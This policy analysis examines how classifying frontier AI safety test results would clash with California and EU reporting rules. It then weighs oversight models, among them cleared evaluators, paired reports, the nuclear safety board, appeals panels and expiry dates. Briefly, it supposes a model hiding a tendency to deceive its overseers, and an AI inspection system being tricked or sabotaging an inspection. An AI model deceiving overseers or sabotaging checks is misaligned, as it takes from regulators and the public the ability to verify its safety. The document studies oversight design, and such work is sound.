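No public record shows a developer removing a classified result from a California report, so no court has tested these readings. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. California could usefully specify the minimum a developer must disclose about a redaction.

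#### A European regulator that must receive a report

The conflict with European law is more serious, because an American secrecy rule would probably not excuse a company for breaking that law. Anthropic offers its models in the European Economic Area through an Irish company. If the American parent could not lawfully share a classified result with the Irish company, the Irish company could not include it in its report to the EU's AI Office.

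Under its voluntary Code of Practice, the AI Office might accept a report that omits a classified result. But it can also demand information under Article 91 of the AI Act and evaluate a model under Article 92, with independent experts if needed. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified American threshold. If the office demanded the missing result, the developer would break European law by withholding it or American law by handing it over. The European fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To avoid breaking either law, the developer might have to keep the model out of Europe.

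The office could instead run its own hacking test without using the American result. This would satisfy the regulator without disclosing an American secret, but Washington would not control the result. The US government could prevent the test by blocking access to the model. Its export controls cut off European users in June 2026, though no account of those weeks describes the AI Office demanding a report or a test. If methods were secret, the office could probably still test the model from outside but could not examine its design. If research were born secret, sharing even a test score with Brussels would require American permission, and the developer might be unable to release the model in Europe.

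A developer could promise to go to court if a government ordered it to stop publishing safety reports, but it would have to obey a valid order while the case continued. Microsoft made a similar promise after President Trump's tariffs of April 2025, when it tried to reassure European customers by saying it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe.

#### A promise to publish before deployment

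If the government classified test results in one area, Anthropic could still publish a system card with each new model, but the card would omit those results. Whether that would serve the purpose of the promise to publish depends on how much is left out. A card without its 14 pages on hacking would still be useful, but a card with only the chapters on welfare and harmful requests would not support a decision to release a frontier model.

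If the government forbade the whole card, the company could keep its promise only by holding back the model, which would mean losing the product. Releasing the model without a card would break the promise, but a purely voluntary promise carries no automatic legal penalty. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a promise written into a company's framework for California can be legally binding even if the company first made it voluntarily.

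In the disputes of 2026, officials limited the use of models but left the documents about them public. If a rule made results secret, millions of people could instead use a model without being allowed to read its most important test results.

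## Arrangements that could keep outside checks working under secrecy

A government that makes AI test results secret could still let someone outside both the developer and the classifying agency check them. That person would need to see the secret material and be free to tell the public something about it, including things the agency would rather keep quiet. The United States has tried this with nuclear weapons plants, spy agencies and submarine reactors. Some of the arrangements worked well for decades, but they depended on the government to hand over documents and fill board seats. By 2026 it had largely stopped doing both for the weapons plants.

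### Cleared evaluators with a right to publish

A cleared evaluator is an outside tester who holds a security clearance and may therefore see classified material. For AI, the arrangement could work in four steps:

1. Congress sets up a body of evaluators with a legal right to see everything relevant to a model's safety, so that no agency has to agree each time that they need to know.
2. The evaluators test the model in a secure room and read the government's own test, threshold and results.
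3. They write a full classified report and a short public verdict. The verdict might be that the model can break into well-defended networks without help and that its safeguards did not prevent this.
4. The agency has a fixed number of days to object that the verdict contains a secret. It cannot change the conclusion, and a third party settles disputes over wording.

The fourth step would be the hardest to get. People with clearances normally agree to submit their writing for review before publishing, and the agency decides what to cut. METR has negotiated better terms with Anthropic, but a company's contract cannot release anyone from a secrecy law.

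The closest precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government shielded its weapons plants from independent oversight during the Cold War to maximise production, and workers and neighbours suffered serious harm. Congress created the board in 1988 with five seats for nuclear safety experts, no more than three of whom may belong to the same political party. Its staff of about 110 oversees roughly 100 facilities.

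The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) cannot fine anyone or close a plant. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the board's legal right to "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, staff and information. The board must publish its formal recommendations, and the Energy Secretary must answer them in writing. Its resident inspectors also write weekly public reports, and DNFSB (2026) counted 249 of these in fiscal 2025.

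Many of the board's findings reveal nothing about how to build a bomb. For example, the designers of a planned plutonium plant in South Carolina assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before receiving any radiation. The board pointed out that other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and asked for an explanation.

This arrangement broke down within a year. In July 2025 the board told Congress that the Energy Department had refused it nothing in the previous six months (DNFSB, 2025). In January 2026 it again reported no formal refusals but complained of delays (DNFSB, 2026). In its July 2026 letter to Congress, it listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026). Officials had cut off its staff's access to safety reports, schedules and meetings that had been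 open to them for years. The board could not review the electrical testers that workers at the Pantex plant in Texas use to protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity. In April it had asked the Energy Secretary either to grant its requests or to refuse them formally, but got no answer (DNFSB, 2026).

The public also lost access to inspectors' reports, which the board stopped posting while it worked with the department on a "document sensitivity review", according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) reported that in November the board still lacked full access to the government's nuclear site in Nevada.

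By then the board had one member left. GAO (2025) had warned that a single member could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. DNFSB's *Board Tools* describes the board's subpoena power as something it uses in conducting hearings, so the vacancies probably took away its main means of forcing the department to comply. President Trump had nominated nobody. Congress had made the problem worse with a 2019 law that barred most members from staying on after their terms expire.

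The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members hold clearances, is a similar body for the intelligence agencies. In 2014 it published an unclassified report on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the next year. The board ran into the same trouble in January 2025, when President Trump removed three of its members and left it without a quorum.

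A law setting up a body of AI evaluators could let members serve until their successors arrive, and could penalize refusals to give them access. For example, if an agency withheld a test result from the evaluators, the law could allow the developer to publish its own result. Officials would resist this, but a right of access without a penalty did not protect the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

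Cleared evaluation is also slow and expensive. Congress gave the DNFSB $42 million for fiscal 2026. NRC OIG's *Audit of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's Review Agendas* found that about half the reviews the board planned for fiscal 2019 to 2024 had carried over from earlier years. AI evaluators would have to work much faster. Many good evaluators are foreigners who could not easily get an American clearance, and those with a clearance might hesitate to displease the agency that could revoke it.

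The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that defence research centres assess the government's standards, which would avoid some of the delay. The candidates include centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use. The public would benefit little unless the centres could also publish their conclusions.

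Security clearances could help outside evaluators choose what to test. An evaluator without one might spend weeks on a kind of attack that nobody is planning. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, expects knowledge of how hostile groups try to use AI to stay behind "highly classified walls". Hersman is especially worried about biology, where companies and government have no established way to share such information.

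### Paired classified and public reports

Evaluators, developers or officials could also write two versions of a report. They would finish the classified version first, then write a public one that reaches the same conclusions and indicates where evidence is missing. A reader with a security clearance who wrote neither version would compare them and certify that the public one is not misleading.

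American inspectors general have published findings from a classified review. In 2008 Congress told the inspectors general of several agencies to review President George W. Bush's secret surveillance programme, which included wiretapping without warrants. Their public report, released in July 2009, disclosed that in the programme's first years a single Justice Department lawyer had written the legal opinions supporting it, without the usual review by colleagues. Publishing this serious finding did not reveal how the agencies intercepted calls. The classified report stayed secret until 2015, when the government released a redacted version after the *New York Times* sued.

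The main drawback is delay, because the authors and the agency argue over each sentence. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted in April 2014 to publish a summary of its report on the CIA's interrogation of prisoners, but the summary didn't come out until that December. Anthropic took about as long in 2026 to go from announcing Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5.2.

The public version can also be more reassuring than the secret one even if every sentence in it is true. Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research differed in this way, and readers learned of it only because METR had seen both. A fixed form would make such differences harder to hide. On it, evaluators could state whether the model crossed the threshold, how confident they were, and whether secret evidence made the risk look higher or lower. They would have to publish the form for every model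 they tested, because otherwise a missing form could itself reveal secret information.

### Congress and inspectors general

Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, and some of their staff hold clearances. A law could require the NSA to send the relevant committees each decision on whether a model is a covered frontier model, with the test results behind it. The committees could question officials in private, cut a programme's budget or change the law. Under a 1976 rule, the Senate can vote to publish classified information over the President's objection.

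Legislators often lack the expertise to evaluate the secret information they receive. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned of President Bush's surveillance programme. He wrote to the Vice President that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and could not evaluate the programme because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff. A senator who received a model's score on a secret hacking test would have much the same problem. Committees would need their own AI specialists with security clearances, and the law would have to let members consult them.

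Inspectors general work inside agencies but report to both the agency head and Congress. They can read internal files and interview staff, so the NSA's inspector general could check whether officials apply the secret threshold the same way to every developer. Congress has used inspectors general against excessive secrecy before. The Reducing Over-Classification Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* dates to October 2010, required them to evaluate at least twice whether their agencies were classifying information properly.

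An inspector general is still part of the agency under review and can be fired. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. Auditors outside the agency are harder to remove, and they can also help oversight bodies fix their own problems. In 2018, outside reviews found that quarrels among members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) had damaged its work, and by 2025 the board had made 36 of the 41 improvements that auditors and reviewers recommended, according to GAO.

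AI legislation could easily copy the reporting requirement in the DNFSB's law. Every six months, the board must report to Congress each written request for information that the Energy Secretary denied. The public knows about the eight refusals of 2026 because of this requirement. The reporting alerted legislators while they could still act, although it did not get the documents released.

### Appeals against classification

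The United States already has an appeals body, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Someone whose request for a classified document is denied must appeal within the agency before going to the panel. A requester can go directly to the panel if the agency takes more than a year to decide the request or more than 180 days to decide the internal appeal. The panel's decisions bind the whole government, and only the President can overrule them.

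Appeals to the declassification panel would be a strong check if they were quick. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from ISOO, the National Archives office that supervises classification, reports a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals. More than half are in the backlog because an agency missed a deadline. According to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), most cases take many years, and requesters have little idea when the panel will decide theirs.

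Under procedures set out in August 2026, the panel can vote to return a request the agency has not answered, and the agency then has up to another year to make its first decision, plus 30 days for notification (ISOO, 2026). A requester could therefore wait more than two years for a first answer. A better change is that agencies must update their classification guides to match when the panel releases a piece of information. One ruling that AI test scores need no protection could therefore lead to the release of many other documents.

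The panel would need changes before it could handle AI cases. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the President's national security staff, and a CIA representative joins for that agency's cases. No seat is for a scientist or an outside tester. Executive Order 13526 also exempts from review any information that comes from the current President's staff or from offices that only advise the President. Agencies need not review information involved in a pending lawsuit either, so Protect Democracy's case over the AI framework probably blocks review of the framework until the case ends.

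Cleared evaluators could also use the order's internal challenge procedure, which is meant to include an impartial review and protection from retaliation. But the procedure excludes documents under prepublication review, which could include the evaluators' reports. A law on AI secrecy should ensure that the procedure covers those reports.

A separate AI panel could include cleared scientists from outside government and decide within 30 days whether information should stay secret. If it missed the deadline, the information would become public. The order already has a similar rule for some old records. When the National Declassification Center refers a record to another agency and gets no final answer within a year, that agency can no longer keep its information in the record secret. Release by default would be too risky for a working cyber attack, but it seems reasonable for a test score.

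### Dates when secrecy ends

Classifications already have end dates. Records of lasting historical value become public automatically after 25 years unless an exemption applies. The exemptions cover information that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction or would reveal current weaknesses in important systems, and some of it can stay secret for 50 or 75 years. An official could apply one of these exemptions to many AI test results.

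Deadlines also fail when agencies do not prepare for them. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) complains that important records of the 11 September attacks were still secret more than two decades later, although the commission that investigated the attacks wanted them released. The records include a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence the President received in the three years before the attacks. Congressional leaders appoint four of the board's nine members. The board can recommend that the President release such records but cannot order their release.

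Much shorter periods of secrecy would make sense for AI. By July 2026, the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 was roughly as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Once an open model has these abilities, anyone can measure them, so keeping the older American model's score secret protects very little. The government could release scores after six months or a year, and details of a software flaw once most users had installed the patch. It might never release a recipe for a dangerous virus.

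Scores published after a year's delay can still show how often models cross the government's threshold and whether officials judged them well, though they come too late to help a hospital decide whether to buy a model. Readers need this record of past reviews to decide how much to trust the next secret one. To stop agencies from postponing every release date, the law could require someone other than the official who classified the score to approve each extension, and require the government to publish how many extensions it granted.

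### Public safety findings and secret methods

The US Navy's reactor programme nearly follows a rule that safety findings are public and methods are secret. It keeps its reactor designs secret, but it publishes yearly reports on workers' radiation exposure and on radioactivity around its ships and bases, so people who live near a base can learn whether radiation has leaked. Congress left the programme outside the remit of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), and it doesn't need a licence from the civilian nuclear regulator, but it has sent new designs to that regulator for a safety review.

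The programme mostly measures its own radiation, so readers have to trust its figures unless outsiders can take samples too. State and federal agencies can test harbour water for radiation that escapes into it, but a model's hidden tendency to deceive its overseers leaves no such physical trace until it causes trouble.

An AI version of the rule could list facts that the government may never classify: that a review took place, whether the model passed, whether testers defeated its safeguards, any serious incident, and what the developer did about it. The list would have to be in the law, because officials who could decide case by case what counts as a safety finding could withhold many findings by labelling them something else. When the National Nuclear Security Administration resumed sending the DNFSB some of its reports in 2026, it blacked out whatever it considered unrelated to defence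 nuclear facilities. The board complained that the redactions hid information it needed to judge safety.

Safety knowledge is easiest to separate from capability knowledge when a finding is reported as a short verdict. People can learn that a model's safeguards failed without learning how to defeat them. Other researchers also need the method used to defeat them, but it may help an attacker. Developers could give the method to cleared evaluators immediately and publish it after fixing the fault, much as security researchers do with software flaws.

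Some research does not fit a rule that publishes safety work and classifies capability work, because it is both. Researchers interested in safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It makes models better at refusing harmful requests, but it also helped turn them into commercial products such as ChatGPT. A government could reasonably have called it a safety method to publish or a capability method to hide. Even a published safety finding may be impossible to check if training methods stay secret. For example, nobody can check a claim that training did not reward deception without knowing how the developer trained the model.

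A rule that separates findings from methods would also create a middle category between secret and open research, which Directive 189 avoids. This category is worth accepting for a private developer's results if the alternative is to classify the whole report, but it would be a loss for university research that is now entirely open.

### Checking a ban on research

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Scher considers a more drastic scenario in which governments have agreed to halt the development of superintelligence, and asks how each could check that the others are complying. The paper builds on a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, which would restrict both AI chips and research. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep running their existing models but would have to stop research aimed at making frontier models more capable.

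Scher leaves open exactly which research to ban. The main target is work likely to advance frontier capabilities. Governments might also ban research on better AI chips and on distributed training. Other sensitive research could continue under monitoring.

The paper lists 28 ways to check compliance or make cheating harder. Eight would help find secret projects, twelve apply to known AI organisations, five track how known chips are used, and three are meant to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. For secret projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary spying to work best. A whistleblower scheme could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

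For known organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it found forbidden research, so they would not have to see the company's other secrets. The same idea could help with safety checks under secrecy, because a reviewer could confirm a narrow claim about a model without seeing the training method. But Scher concedes that someone might trick the AI system, that the system might try to sabotage the inspection, and that inspectors would struggle to confirm that it had read everything.

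Scher also lists review before publication, citing the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents. Organisations doing sensitive research would submit their results to the inspecting authority, which would check them for forbidden content. The authority would then censor as well as inspect, so it would need an outside check of its own. Scher leaves the authority's design open as a political question, but warns that bad actors could use these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

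Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Scher cites an earlier estimate by MIRI's Peter Barnett that developers could have worked out about half of the new methods behind two well-known models with less computing power than eight advanced Nvidia chips provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in a small test fail in a big one, so a serious project would also need larger experiments, which are easier to detect, and inspectors would have some chance of catching it. That chance will shrink if AI systems become able to do the research themselves, because a secret project would then still need chips but very few people who might reveal it.

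Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Scher ends the paper uncertain about how easily countries could verify such restrictions.

Scher's plan conflicts with ordinary national secrecy. Countries that do not trust each other would want to choose their own inspectors to look inside American companies. If the United States classified its companies' research and let only cleared Americans see it, those inspectors could not inspect it. A government that hopes to join such an agreement later should be careful about what it classifies now.

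### Fewer secrets, guarded more strictly

Justice Potter Stewart wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because people stop taking the markings seriously. Many reviews of American secrecy have reached a similar conclusion. In the 1990s an Energy Department review of nuclear secrets recommended releasing a great deal of information and protecting the most dangerous of the rest more strictly.

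For AI, a narrow list might contain working attacks on unpatched software, instructions for making mass-casualty weapons, and the government's test questions. Each entry would include the harm that disclosure could cause and when the secrecy would end. Model weights need strong protection against theft, but companies can provide much of it without classification. Test scores, thresholds described in words, and the rules for reviewing models would stay off the list.

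If the government kept the list of classified items short, fewer people would need clearances, and outside evaluators could do most of their work in the open and go to a secure room only for the rest. Officials could also spend more on protecting each secret.

The principle works less well for training methods. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which are hard to secure, so even strict rules might not keep them secret for long.

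Narrow lists also tend to grow. An official who releases something harmful may face an inquiry, while one who keeps too much secret rarely does, although the executive order allows penalties for both. The White House's *21st Century Government* presented the order as the first to require agencies to review their classification guides for unnecessary secrecy, but each agency's own officials and experts carry out the reviews. For AI, cleared outsiders could take part, and each entry could expire after a year unless officials justified it again.

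The best objection to a short list is that officials might leave off something dangerous and be unable to withdraw it once it was published. They could partly reduce this risk with a temporary hold. A developer that found a new kind of danger would keep the details private for, say, 30 days while cleared experts decided whether to add it to the list, but could still warn the public that the danger existed.
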